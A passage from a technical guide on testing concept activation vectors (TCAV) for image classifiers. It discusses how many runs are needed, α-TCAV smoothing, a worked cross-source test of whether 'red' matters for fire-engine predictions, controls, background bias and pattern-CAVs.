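Wenkmann and Garreau also tested how to divide a fixed supply of 2,000 random images. The average score became more stable as they split the images into more, smaller sets. They recommend using many comparison images per run when the CAV itself must be stable, and several independent runs when the TCAV score must be stable. In their experiments, doubling the number of runs made the computation take about 1.5 times as long.

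Schnoor and colleagues dispute this way of splitting the images. Smaller sets give noisier CAVs, and noise pulls the expected score towards 0.5. In their model, an image with average sensitivity $\mu$ has a positive sign with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $n$ is now the number of images per run, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is the standard deviation of the sensitivity, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose an image has a positive sign 98% of the time when one run uses all the images. With the same images split into ten runs, it contributes 0.74 on average, and with forty runs 0.62. The standard deviation of its contribution falls only from 0.15 to 0.14 with ten runs, and to 0.08 with forty. Splitting can therefore produce a score that is very repeatable and much too close to neutral.

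Both sides describe a real effect, but the conflict largely disappears when random photographs are plentiful, as they usually are. The user can then choose a fairly large *N* and add runs without reducing it. *N* should be the same for every source being compared, because a source with fewer comparison images per run could score closer to 0.5 for that reason alone.

### Replacing the count of signs

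Schnoor and colleagues also propose α-TCAV, which replaces the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

$$\text{TCAV}_\alpha = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x \in X_k} \Phi\big(\alpha\, S_{C,k,l}(x)\big)$$

A strongly positive sensitivity still counts as almost 1 and a strongly negative one as almost 0, but a sensitivity near zero counts as about ½. Increasing the parameter α makes the transition sharper and brings the formula closer to ordinary TCAV. At α = 0, every image counts as ½.

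A single α for the whole class would ignore that some sensitivities are noisier than others. The practical version therefore divides each sensitivity $S(x)$ by $\tau(x)$, its standard deviation across redraws of the images used to build the CAV, and averages $\Phi(\kappa\, S(x)/\tau(x))$. For a difference-of-means CAV, $\tau(x)$ is easy to estimate from the dot products of the gradient for image $x$ with the activations of each concept and comparison image. The estimate of $\tau(x)^2$ is the variance of these products within the concept set divided by the number of concept images, plus the same quantity for the comparison set.

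Schnoor and colleagues recommend two values of κ. Setting κ = 1 makes each image contribute the probability that its underlying sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior preference for either sign. Setting $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$ gives a score from a single CAV that has the same expected value as the average score over *s* smaller runs, and no greater variance.

Neither choice of κ fully solves the problem of borderline images. If an image's average sensitivity is exactly zero, then $S(x)/\tau(x)$ has a standard deviation of 1 at any *N*, because the numerator and denominator shrink together as *N* grows. With κ = 1, the image's contribution is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the ten-image example, this lowers the standard deviation of the class score from 0.20 to 0.12, and adding more comparison images doesn't lower it further. With κ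 set to match five runs, the standard deviation is 0.07, compared with 0.09 for actually averaging five runs.

Schnoor and colleagues tested α-TCAV on labelled bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten classes and three training seeds for the network. They redrew the concept and comparison images 250 times per setting, with 40, 160 or 400 images in total per draw. Standard TCAV varied most from draw to draw. The version matched to five runs varied least and closely followed the actual five-run average. Smoothing barely changed the concept rankings, so its main benefit is a more stable score with a clearer interpretation.

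The bird experiment also provides evidence on matched comparison images. It used two reference CAVs for an attribute. One was computed from all the pictures with and without the attribute, and the other by making this contrast within each species and averaging the results. Comparing within species helps separate the attribute from other features of the species that tend to have it. The shares of positive signs under the two CAVs could differ considerably, and smoothing can't correct for that.

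### Deciding when there are enough runs

With the 500 runs typical of the original paper, the t-test can find a mean barely above 0.5 statistically significant. With only two runs, as in the software's sample call, scores of 0.90 and 0.94 fail the test at the 0.025 threshold (*p* ≈ 0.03), although both are far above 0.5. The sample call is fine for checking that the software works, but not for drawing conclusions about a network.

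A better approach is to choose the number of runs by the precision the user needs:

1. Fix the layer, the type of linear classifier, the class images, the kind of comparison images and their number *N*.
2. Choose a margin of error that is small enough for the intended conclusion, such as ±0.05.
3. Do 30 pilot runs, each with newly drawn comparison images, and calculate the standard deviation of the scores.
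4. Calculate the number of runs needed for a 95% interval of that width, which is $s = (1.96 \times \text{standard deviation} / \text{margin})^2$, and add runs until there are that many.
5. Double *N* and repeat the pilot. If the average moves away from 0.5 by more than the margin, the original *N* was too small.
6. Repeat the pilot with a different collection of comparison images of the same kind, to check that the result doesn't depend on one folder.

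The required number depends heavily on the layer. The first two standard deviations below are for "striped" in Martin's thesis, and the third is for the random CAVs at the last layer.

| Layer of Inception V3 | Standard deviation between runs | Runs for ±0.05 | Runs for ±0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed8 | 0.07 | 8 | 48 |
| mixed9 | 0.31 | 148 | 923 |
| mixed10 | 0.50 | 385 | 2,401 |

At mixed8, the pilot alone is enough for a margin of ±0.05. The last row is the worst case, since a score between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. The 500 runs in the original paper therefore guarantee a margin of about ±0.04 at any layer, though many concepts need fewer runs. To estimate the *difference* between two sources with the same margin, each source needs twice as many runs. The user should set the margin in advance and not stop as soon as the difference becomes significant, because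 with enough repeated checks, random variation alone will eventually cross the threshold.

These runs keep the concept images fixed, so they leave out part of the variation within a source. To include it, the user can train each CAV on a random half of the concept images and new comparison images. This overstates the variation somewhat, because half a set gives a noisier CAV than the full set. When Wenkmann and Garreau drew concept sets of different sizes from the same pool, larger sets generally gave more stable CAVs for all four kinds of data. They warn that a large set can still represent the concept badly.

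Adding runs cannot remove a bias that all the concept images share. With the invented photographs of red vehicles, redrawing the comparison images would scatter the CAV around a direction that is half red and half vehicle. The average score would settle near 1.0, and its interval would narrow as runs were added. Similarly, in the bird experiment, the error of some smoothed scores relative to the within-species reference grew slightly as Schnoor and colleagues used more images. They attribute this to the random variation shrinking and exposing the systematic difference between the two directions.

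## Designing and analysing a test across sources

More runs with the same concept images can't reveal a bias that all those images share, but a second set can if it doesn't share the bias. Kim and colleagues expect a meaningful concept to score consistently when the comparison images change. A cross-source test checks for the same consistency when the concept images change and the rest of the analysis stays the same. There seems to be no published test of this kind for colours. Astolfi and colleagues compared 41 concepts across real and generated images, but all were textures, materials or objects, so it is unclear how much agreement to expect for "red".

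### Write down the claim first

The claim should be specific enough that the test could show it to be false. For fire engines, it could be: "At this layer of this network, moving a fire-engine picture towards red and away from blue, green and yellow raises the fire-engine output, whichever reasonable set of colour images defines the direction." The test uses several image sources to check the last part of this claim.

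The researcher also has to decide what counts as agreement before computing any scores. For this claim, three conditions would be reasonable:

- In every source, the 95% interval for red's average score lies above 0.5.
- In every source, red ranks first among the four colours.
- The averages of any two sources differ by less than 0.15.

Someone who only wants to know whether red counts towards a model's fire engine classification could drop the third condition, which matters mainly for quoting the score as a number.

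A difference that isn't statistically significant does not show that two sources agree. If each source has ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.08, the 95% interval for the difference between their averages is the observed difference plus or minus about 0.075. An observed difference of 0.07 would not be significant, yet the true difference could be as large as 0.145. To show agreement, the whole interval has to fit inside the chosen margin. With a margin of 0.10, the observed difference must be below 0.025 with ten runs per source, or below about 0.064 with 40.

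### Collect sources that differ in kind

Two search engines may return many of the same pictures, so they make a poor pair of sources. It is better to collect images in ways that are unlikely to share the same faults:

| Source | How to obtain red images | What may come along with the colour |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dataset | Select pictures by colour label | Objects that are typically red |
| Web photographs | Search for "red" with a list of everyday objects | Studio backdrops, retouching, popular products |
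| Flat patches | Fill a square with red by program | Absence of edges, objects and depth |
| Recoloured photographs | Paint neutral objects in each colour | Traces of the editing |
| Generated images | Prompt an image generator | The generator's usual style and subjects |

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* that either patches or coloured objects can define a colour. For their colour tests on GoogLeNet, they used patches with random noise, which they say follows the original TCAV paper. If they are right, the published fire-engine scores may also come from noisy patches, although Kim and colleagues mention only datasets and an image search engine. A test meant for comparison with the published chart should therefore include patches. Their shade should vary, because identical red squares amount to a single example.

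All sources should use the same definition of red, such as a range of hues and a minimum saturation. Otherwise, one source may contain mostly bright red images and another mostly dark red ones. Red images can be selected automatically by subtracting the average of the green and blue channels from the red channel and taking the images with the highest values. Pfau and colleagues suggest using the 100 validation images with the highest intensity in the red channel alone, but this could also select white images, which have the highest possible intensity in all three channels.

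Prompts can also introduce other colours. Astolfi and colleagues used a texture prompt that encourages "rich, colorful surfaces", which is harmless for "woven" but not for "red". The cost of generating images is unlikely to be an obstacle, since their GPT-Image-1 pictures, including the edited class images, cost about $150 in total.

Fire engines have to be removed from every source, and I would leave out other vehicles too, since a vehicle component in the CAV could raise the score by itself. Pfau and colleagues also recommend that each colour have the same number of pictures from each class. If 10 of the red pictures show chairs, 10 of the blue ones should as well.

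One suggestion is to choose the concept set whose random control scores vary least, because this makes real effects easier to detect. That may be sensible for someone who can use only one set, but in a cross-source test it would discard the sets that might give different results.

### Why recolouring isolates the colour

Suppose a researcher photographs mugs, umbrellas, chairs and other things that come in any colour, and paints each object red, blue, green and yellow in an image editor. Write $a(x,c)$ for the activations of photograph $x$ in colour $c$, and split them into three parts:

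$$a(x,c) = g(x) + h(c) + i(x,c)$$

Here $g$ is what the photograph contributes regardless of colour, $h$ is what the colour contributes regardless of the photograph, and $i$ is what depends on the combination. For example, making a banana red may affect the network's response differently from making a mug red, because bananas are rarely red.

If the red and the blue set contain the same photographs, the difference of means is

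$$\bar a_{\text{red}} - \bar a_{\text{blue}} = h(\text{red}) - h(\text{blue}) + \overline{i(x,\text{red}) - i(x,\text{blue})}$$

The term $g$ cancels exactly. If the two sets contained different photographs, the difference $\bar g_{\text{red}} - \bar g_{\text{blue}}$ would remain. It shrinks as the sets grow if the photographs are assigned to the sets at random. But if red pictures on a website tend to show sports cars and blue ones the sea, collecting more of them won't remove the difference.

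Taking the example images from a different website changes the objects, backgrounds, lighting, cropping and file compression at once. If the score then falls from 0.9 to 0.5, any of these changes could be the cause. In the recoloured set, the red and blue pictures differ only in colour and in any side effects of the recolouring.

The editor should equalise the brightness of the different colour versions, because on a standard screen pure green is more than three times as bright as pure red, and pure blue is only a third as bright as red. Every version should also go through the same editing steps. If the red pictures were originals and the blue ones edited copies, the CAV could represent the absence of editing. The exact cancellation applies only when the CAV is a difference of means, since other linear classifiers don't weight all the images equally.

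Paired images also let you check whether red has a single direction at the chosen layer. Pfau and colleagues subtract the activations of each original from those of its edited copy and measure how well one direction reproduces all the differences. They report accuracies of 24% to 44% for textures on clothing and 37% to 84% for a change of contrast in tissue slides, depending on the layer. The formula in their paper appears to measure error instead of accuracy, so these figures are only a rough guide. If painting objects red shifts each photograph's activations in a different direction, one CAV can't represent the colour well, and different sources will probably give different results.

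### Match the sets and fix the rest

The CAVs should all use the same number of concept images, such as 50, because smaller sets give noisier directions. Astolfi and colleagues had 200 generated images for each concept but only 50 to 120 real ones, so set size may explain part of the difference between their full sets. Schnoor and colleagues consider equal numbers of concept and comparison images the natural choice when comparison images are easy to obtain.

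Images from every source should also be preprocessed in the same way. Captum's tutorial resizes each picture to 256 pixels on its shorter side, crops the central 224 by 224 pixels and standardises the colour channels. The crop can remove a red umbrella at the edge of a photograph, so the researcher should inspect the cropped images and discard those with too little red, for instance less than 30% of the frame. Flat patches will still contain more red than any photograph, so the report should state the average share of red for each source.

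The test keeps the network's weights, the layer, the fire-engine pictures and the type of linear classifier the same for every source. It also fixes the classifier's settings, including the optimiser, which is the procedure that searches for the classifier's best weights. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that without regularisation, different optimisers can find different directions when a classifier separates its training images perfectly. Tuning the regularisation separately for each source, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did for each classifier, would add another difference between sources. Computing the concept direction as a difference of means involves no such settings.

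Testing the claim above requires relative TCAV, with blue, green and yellow comparison images from the same source as the red ones. Each source has to supply all four colours anyway, because each colour serves as the concept in turn. A separate analysis that contrasts every red set with the same pool of random photographs shows how much the style of each source matters. In that analysis, any disagreement must come from the red images, but the CAV for the patches can also encode their flatness.

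Each run needs its own comparison images, so ten runs with 17 images of each rival colour require 170 images per colour. With recoloured photographs, each run can instead randomly reassign a rival colour to each photograph, so the red set and the comparison set always show the same objects.

### Controls

A cosine similarity of 0.55 between the CAVs of two sources is hard to judge without knowing how similar two CAVs from the *same* source would be. To find out, the researcher splits one source into two halves, with as many images in each as in the cross-source comparison, and trains a CAV on each half. If the CAVs are differences of means and each uses its own comparison images, the split-half similarities also allow a correction for sampling error:

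$$\text{corrected similarity} = \frac{\cos(v_A, v_B)}{\sqrt{\cos(v_{A1}, v_{A2})\,\cos(v_{B1}, v_{B2})}}$$

The numerator compares sources A and B, and the denominator contains the similarity between the halves of each. This works because independent sampling errors are nearly at right angles to each other and to the underlying directions, so they leave the dot product between two CAVs unchanged on average but make each vector longer, which lowers every cosine. With split-half similarities of 0.80 and 0.90, a similarity of 0.55 becomes 0.65, so the two sources' CAVs differ in direction by more than sampling error explains. The same 0.55 becomes 1.00 if the split-half similarities are 0.50 and 0.60, in which case sampling error alone could explain the whole difference.

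In Astolfi and colleagues' CLIP comparison, the average similarity between real and generated images was 0.67 to 0.71, only slightly below the 0.74 among the real images themselves. Without that baseline, the similarity between real and generated images would look low.

The halves should also give similar scores. Both halves can still reflect the habits of the person who collected them, so it helps to have two people collect web photographs independently from the same instructions.

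#### Random images posing as a concept

The next control is the random CAV, which uses random photographs in place of the red images. It needs more than one set of them, because any fixed set of 50 photographs has peculiarities, perhaps a few more beaches than usual, that affect the CAV however often the comparison images change. The average score for a single set can therefore settle at 0.58 or 0.43, and either value will be significant in a t-test with enough runs.

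Pfau and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested colours for the class "apron", which they had chosen because colour seemed irrelevant to it. The TCAV result was significant by the t-test at every layer they examined. Some of these results could be genuine, since nobody knows whether GoogLeNet uses colour to classify aprons, but a test that never returns a negative result isn't much use.

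A better reference is the spread of average scores over many random sets. With 20 sets, a meaningless "red" would lie further from 0.5 than all of them about once in 21 attempts. Pfau and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "red" and "other colour" among the images, retrains the CAV and computes a new score. They repeat this 500 times. The *p*-value is the share of shuffled scores that are at least as far from 0.5 as the real one:

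$$p = \frac{\#\{n : |T_n - 0.5| \ge |T_{\text{red}} - 0.5|\}}{500}$$

Here $T_{\text{red}}$ is the score with the correct labels and $T_n$ the score after shuffle $n$. For textures and great white sharks, another pair they considered unrelated, the permutation test reduced TCAV's rate of significant results from 100% to a still-high 60%, before any correction for multiple tests. The test also can't show whether colour or something that accompanies it separates the red images from the rest, because shuffling breaks both associations.

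Anyone who adapts Captum's tutorial for this control should replace its t-test. The tutorial trains a classifier to separate striped from random images, then compares the scores for the classifier's two sides. Their CAVs point in exactly opposite directions, so a score of 0.98 for "striped" implies a score of 0.02 for the random side. Treating the two scores as independent makes the t-statistic about 1.4 times as large as in a test against 0.5.

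#### An irrelevant colour

The researcher can also test a colour that should have nothing to do with fire engines, such as purple. In relative TCAV, the comparison images for purple must not include red, for a reason that a little algebra makes clear. For one fire-engine picture, let $r_c$ be the dot product of its gradient with the average activations for colour $c$, and let $\bar r$ be the average over all $K$ colours. The sensitivity to colour $c$ relative to the others, before scaling the CAV, is

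$$r_c - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c' \neq c} r_{c'} = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(r_c - \bar r)$$

For each picture, these values add up to zero across the colours, so unless they are all zero, the picture has a positive sensitivity to at least one colour and a negative sensitivity to at least one other. If the network responds to red and ignores all differences between the other colours, red scores 1 and each of the others scores 0. Purple would then score 0 only because its comparison images include red ones.

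Even with red removed, purple may not score 0.5, since TCAV counts a tiny sensitivity as much as a large one. The control shows how far from 0.5 an irrelevant colour can score. If purple scores 0.15 in one source and 0.85 in another, a score of 0.81 for red is weak evidence that red matters. The class "apron" provides a similar check with little extra computation, because the researcher can reuse the red CAVs and only has to compute new gradients.

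### Measure agreement in several ways

No single number captures agreement between sources, because two sources can agree on one measure and disagree on another.

| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of CAVs | The directions | Whether the difference affects fire engines |
| Accuracy on another source's images | Whether one CAV recognises the other source's red | Whether the network uses red, and whether both sources share an accompaniment |
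| TCAV score | The share of positive sensitivities | Their size, and which pictures are positive |
| Side of 0.5 | The direction of the effect | The difference between 0.51 and 0.99 |
| Ranking of colours | The order within each source | How far apart the colours are |

For the accuracy measure, the researcher trains a CAV on each source and tests it on held-out red and other-coloured images from every source. Four sources give a grid of 16 accuracies, which need not be symmetrical. A CAV trained on photographs might classify 90% of flat patches correctly, while one trained on patches classifies only 60% of photographs correctly, where the colour appears alongside many other features.

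A CAV computed as a difference of means doesn't come with a threshold for deciding which images count as red. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues set the threshold halfway between the average projections of the two training sets onto the CAV, $t = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^+ \cdot v + \mu^- \cdot v)$. This threshold may not transfer to other sources. If all images from one source lie slightly further along the CAV, perhaps because they are brighter, the classifier may call them all red even though the red ones still lie furthest along. Reporting the AUC as well helps because it depends only on the order of the images along the CAV.

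Since all sources use the same fire engines, the researcher can also compare signs picture by picture. The raw percentage of matching signs is misleading when the scores are high. If two sources have scores of 0.92 and 0.81, their signs would match on 76% of pictures even if they were unrelated, because 0.92 × 0.81 + 0.08 × 0.19 = 0.76. Only a higher percentage suggests that the two CAVs affect the same pictures in the same way.

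One way to rank the colours is to compare them in pairs. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026), which applies TCAV to models that predict where species live, ranks concepts by counting how often each has the higher relative score against another. Four colours make six pairs, and red can have the higher score in up to three. The two scores in a pair normally add up to 1, so each pair needs only one CAV per run. The comparisons don't always produce a clear order. Red may score higher than blue for most fire engine pictures, blue higher than green, and green higher than red, because a different majority of pictures decides each pair.

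If all four colours were equally likely to come first and the sources were independent, red would rank first in all four sources once in 256 attempts. Such agreement is therefore some evidence for the ranking even with few sources, but only if the sources don't share a fault, such as vehicles in the red pictures.

### A worked illustration

Suppose a researcher tests four of the sources, with ten runs each, and gets these scores for red. The figures are invented, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.08 for every source.

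| Source | Mean score | *t* against 0.5 | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web photographs | 0.92 | 16.60 | Above 0.5 |
| Labelled dataset | 0.81 | 12.25 | Above 0.5 |
| Recoloured photographs | 0.55 | 1.98 | Undecided |
| Flat patches | 0.38 | −4.74 | Below 0.5 |

Each average has a standard error of 0.08/√10 = 0.025, and with 9 degrees of freedom, *t* has to be above 2.26 or below −2.26. Two sources indicate that red counts towards a fire engine, one indicates that it counts against, and one is inconclusive. The claim has therefore failed by the criteria the researcher wrote down at the start.

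Pooling the runs hides this. The 40 scores have a mean of 0.665 and a standard deviation of 0.228, so the standard error is 0.228/√40 = 0.036 and

$$t = \frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.036} = 4.57$$

using unrounded values. With 39 degrees of freedom, the *p*-value is below 0.0001. A researcher who reported only this test would conclude that red clearly matters to the classifier and would give its score as 0.665, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.74. Three of the four sources have averages outside that interval, and so does the fourth.

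The pooled test assumes that the 40 scores are independent. But the ten scores from flat patches all use the same patches, so after seeing a few of them, one can predict the rest fairly well. The alternative is to treat each source as a single observation. The four averages have a variance of

$$s^2 = \frac{0.255^2 + 0.145^2 + (-0.115)^2 + (-0.285)^2}{3} = 0.0602$$

which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.245. The standard error of the overall mean is 0.245/√4 = 0.123, and *t* = 0.165/0.123 = 1.35. With 3 degrees of freedom, *p* is about 0.27. The 95% interval runs from 0.27 to 1.06, past the end of the scale, which is a sign of how little four sources reveal about the average over all possible sources.

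#### How much of the variation comes from the source

The variance of 0.0602 also contains some noise from the runs. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the true variance between sources, $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs within a source, and $n$ the number of runs per source, the source averages have an expected variance of $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/n$. Subtracting the noise gives

$$\sigma_b^2 = 0.0602 - \frac{0.0064}{10} = 0.0595 \approx 0.060$$

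The variance within a source is 0.08² = 0.0064. The source therefore accounts for 0.0595/(0.0595 + 0.0064), or about 90%, of the variance of a single run's score.

With $k$ sources, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{kn} = \frac{0.0595}{4} + \frac{0.0064}{40} = 0.0149 + 0.0002$$

More runs reduce only the second term, which is already negligible. If the researcher did 500 runs per source and the averages stayed the same, the pooled *t* would rise from 4.57 to about 32 without any new pictures of red things, while the *t* for the sources would stay near 1.35.

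Another way to express this is through the effective number of independent scores. With $\rho$ as the 90% share,

$$\frac{kn}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{40}{1 + 9 \times 0.90} \approx 4.4$$

The 40 runs provide about as much information about the average over sources as four or five independent scores would.

#### How many sources would be enough

If the mean and spread stayed the same, *t* would equal 0.673√*k* for *k* sources. Ten sources would give 2.13, just short of the required 2.26, and 11 would give 2.23, barely above the required 2.228. But a new sample of sources won't have exactly the same mean and spread, so a researcher who plans for 11 would have only about an even chance of a significant result. An 80% chance would take about 20 sources.

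Even a significant result would show only that the average over sources is above 0.5. Individual sources could still fall well below it, so the result would not establish the original claim that red raises the output whichever reasonable set of images defines it. The flat patches already contradict that claim.

### What a few hand-picked sources can support

The test with 3 degrees of freedom treats the four sources as a random sample from all the ways someone might collect red pictures. Nobody has a list of those ways to sample from, and the researcher chose these four because they differ. Including an extreme source such as flat patches increases the spread, and including three similar websites reduces it. The *p*-value of 0.27 is therefore a useful correction to the pooled *p*-value, but it doesn't have a precise meaning.

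The estimate of the spread is also rough. Under the usual assumption that source averages are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.245 from four sources is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere between 0.14 and 0.91, although values above 0.5 are impossible for a score between 0 and 1. Quoting the 90% share as a property of TCAV, or even of this network, would be unwise.

Even a few sources can be enough to refute a claim about all reasonable sources, because it takes only one reasonable source that clearly reverses the effect, however the researcher found it. People can disagree about which sources are reasonable. Someone might object, for example, that flat patches are too unlike the network's training images. That objection is more credible if they raised it before seeing the score of 0.38.

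Agreement among sources supports a narrower conclusion. If all four sources had scored between 0.80 and 0.90, and the controls had given the expected results, the researcher could say that the result held for these four kinds of image. They could also rule out any explanation that depends on a feature found in only some of the sources, such as studio backdrops. But they couldn't estimate how likely another source would be to agree.

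If several sources are of the same kind, it makes sense to average their scores first. Otherwise, the combined result from five websites and one set of patches would mostly reflect what the websites have in common.

### Report the sources separately

The main result should be a table or chart with one row per source, showing red's average score, the standard deviation between runs, the number of runs, and the scores of the other colours. The range or standard deviation of the source averages belongs next to any overall mean, and the standard error of that mean should come from the source averages. For the invented data, a fair summary would be:

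Red scored 0.92 with web photographs, 0.81 with a labelled dataset, 0.55 with recoloured photographs and 0.38 with flat patches (ten runs each, standard deviation 0.08). The direction of the effect depends on the images that define red.

Readers also need the image sets to know which "red" the score refers to. Astolfi and colleagues made their dataset public. If copyright prevents researchers from sharing web photographs, they can publish the addresses, a checksum for each file and the layer activations. Others can then recompute the CAVs from the activations even after the pictures have disappeared from the web. Researchers should also publish the search terms and dates, the prompts and generator versions, and the code that cropped or recoloured the images.

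The same applies to the written claim, the criterion for agreement and the control results. The rest of the record consists of the network's exact weights, the layer, the classifier settings, the fire-engine pictures and the comparison images.

The report should list every source the researcher collected, including those they dropped. For each dropped source, it should give the reason and any score they computed. In the illustration, dropping the flat patches as "unnatural" would raise the average score from 0.665 to 0.76 and leave only sources that score above 0.5.

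## Finding why sources disagree, and checking whether agreement is correct

In the worked illustration, red scored 0.92 with web photographs and 0.38 with flat patches. Reporting both scores is honest but doesn't explain why they differ. The checks below can narrow down the cause, starting with the one that takes the least work.

| Check | Result that would confirm the cause |
|---|---|
| Sort unseen images by each CAV | Vehicles of every colour rank high on one CAV and not on the other, so only one CAV includes vehicles |
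| Replace the backgrounds | The scores converge once both sets have the same backgrounds |
| Remove a suspected object | The score moves when the vehicles go, but not when the same number of other pictures go |
| Change the layer | The gap disappears or reverses at neighbouring layers |
| Retrain the network | The gap changes sign between copies trained from different starting points |

### Looking at the extremes

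The sorting that linked "CEO" to pinstripes also works as a first check here, as long as the pictures weren't used to train the CAV. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of neckties with a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties.

For red, the researcher needs a few hundred varied pictures, including red fruit, red vehicles and vehicles in other colours. Two CAVs can also share one ranking. If both have length 1, then

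$$a \cdot v_{\text{web}} - a \cdot v_{\text{patch}} = a \cdot (v_{\text{web}} - v_{\text{patch}})$$

so sorting by the difference between the CAVs puts the pictures that the web CAV favours at one end and those that the patch CAV favours at the other.

People can easily see a theme in any 20 photographs, so someone who doesn't know which end of the ranking is which should count the vehicles at each end. Even a clear difference only suggests that vehicles affect the ranking, because the images may rank high for the vehicles' shiny surfaces. The next two checks change the suspected feature directly.

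### Replacing the background

To test whether backgrounds cause the gap between two sources' scores, the researcher cuts the objects out of both sets of images and pastes them onto the same new scenes. Cutting and pasting leaves artifacts that could also affect the scores, so the researcher makes a control set by pasting each object onto a background from another image in the same source. If the scores converge with shared backgrounds but not in the control, the backgrounds caused the gap.

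The largest study of this kind, *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025), examined concept segmentation, a method related to TCAV in which a linear classifier decides whether the concept is present at each position in a layer's grid. The study used 20 concepts from the Pascal collection and 50 from a version of ImageNet with object outlines, and tested three convolutional classifiers, two vision transformers and two object detectors.

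They randomised backgrounds in three ways:

- They pasted the object onto a photograph from Places205, a collection of scenes.
- They divided the background into irregular cells around eight random points and filled each cell with a piece of a scene (the Voronoi method).
- They pasted the object onto a picture from an image generator, with themes such as jungle, desert, outer space and abstract patterns.

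To measure the bias, they trained classifiers on the original pictures, tested them on objects pasted onto ten kinds of scene, and scored the overlap between the predicted and true outlines. The following figures give the percentage change in overlap compared with arbitrary backgrounds, averaged over the seven networks.

| Concept | Field | Indoors | Machinery | Road | Original background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
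| Car | +10.9 | −17.8 | −27.5 | −6.8 | −6.2 |
| Cat | −1.9 | +8.4 | −0.3 | +2.1 | +10.6 |
| Horse | +8.0 | −12.5 | −15.1 | −0.1 | +7.9 |
| Train | +14.8 | −22.8 | −32.5 | −4.9 | +12.2 |

Machinery lowered the overlap for nearly every concept, so it is probably just a difficult background. Cats and horses give better evidence of bias, because indoor scenes raised the overlap for cats and lowered it for horses, which matches where people usually photograph each animal.

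Schwalbe and colleagues emphasise the danger of failing to detect animals on roads, but their results give this example little support. Road backgrounds changed the overlap by −0.1% for horses and +0.2% for cows. For red foxes, the overlap fell by 0.9% or 2.4%, depending on how they trained the classifier.

They then trained new classifiers on pictures with randomised backgrounds. These did better on randomised test pictures and little or no worse on the original ones. The researchers plot this gain without stating its size, so it is unclear what share of the bias they removed. Using up to 32 new backgrounds per picture worked no better than using one. They suggest that any weakness that remains after this training may lie in the network's own representation, in which case better concept images can't remove it.

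Randomisation also changed the direction of the CAVs, and the three techniques gave results that differed from one another and from those for the original pictures. Showing that the old background was the problem therefore requires the scores to converge, not just the CAV to change.

These segmentation results don't apply directly to TCAV, where the bias could well be larger. A segmentation outline marks the background as not part of the concept, but TCAV labels the whole image "red", so its labels do less to prevent the classifier from using the background.

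### When the linear classifier causes the gap

Two sources can disagree even if their average activations are identical, because a linear classifier also responds to how the activations vary around the average. For two sets with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the direction that separates them best is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activations with and without the concept. This equals the difference of means only in special cases, for example when the activations vary independently and by equal amounts.

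In the invented fire-engine example, the flat patches gave a difference of means of (2, 0) and a score of 0.4. Suppose both activations have a variance of 1 within each set and a correlation of 0.8. The best separating direction is then proportional to (1, −0.8). The second activation doesn't indicate redness, but subtracting it cancels some of the noise in the first. Every fire engine now has a negative sensitivity (for image A, 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4), so the score falls from 0.4 to 0. A source with the same averages but uncorrelated noise would still give 0.4.

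Pahde and colleagues avoid this problem by reversing the prediction. Instead of predicting the label from the activations, they predict the activations from the label. The result is the pattern-CAV:

$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2\,|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\big(a(x) - \bar a\big)\big(t_x - \bar t\big)$$

$t_x$ is +1 for pictures with the concept and −1 for the others, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of these labels, and bars denote averages. The formula is the covariance between each activation and the label, divided by the label's variance. With these two labels, it equals half the difference of means, so scaling it to length 1 gives the difference-of-means CAV from the earlier sections.

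One of their two-dimensional demonstrations multiplies the activation that carries the concept by 1,000. A classifier then needs only a thousandth of the weight on that activation, so its vector turns away from the concept's direction, while the pattern-CAV still points along it. Another demonstration uses a linear model with weights (1, −1) and a concept in the direction (1, 1), which are at right angles, so the model's sensitivity to the concept is zero. As the researchers rotated the noise, the sensitivity measured with a support vector machine varied above and below zero, while the sensitivity measured with the pattern-CAV stayed at zero.

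To test real networks, they made pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept and took the difference in activations as the true direction. The pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's CAV in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, on three datasets. As expected, the support vector machine separated the pictures better.

They also measured the effect on TCAV scores with FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds. They defined each of ten classes by a single part, such as the beak, and randomised the other parts, so a network had to use that part. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, Pattern-CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while the classifiers gave scores closer to 0.5. For ResNet18, every method reached the maximum distance from 0.5. This distance ignores the direction of the effect, so a score of 0 for the defining part would count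 as a perfect result.

The pattern-CAV's clearest practical gain came in removing a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues trained networks on skin photographs in which a timestamp was associated with melanoma, then fine-tuned them with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV. On test pictures that all carried a timestamp, VGG16's accuracy rose from 28% to 69% with the pattern-CAV, compared with 30–37% with CAVs from the four classifiers. The advantage was much smaller in other networks, such as ResNet50, where accuracy reached 71% with the pattern-CAV and 69% with logistic regression.

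Switching to a pattern-CAV can therefore correct differences between sources that come from correlated noise, the scale of the activations or the classifier's settings. It can't remove an object that accompanies the concept. If a share $p$ of the concept images and a share $q$ of the comparison images show a vehicle, and its effect on the activations simply adds to that of redness, the difference of means is

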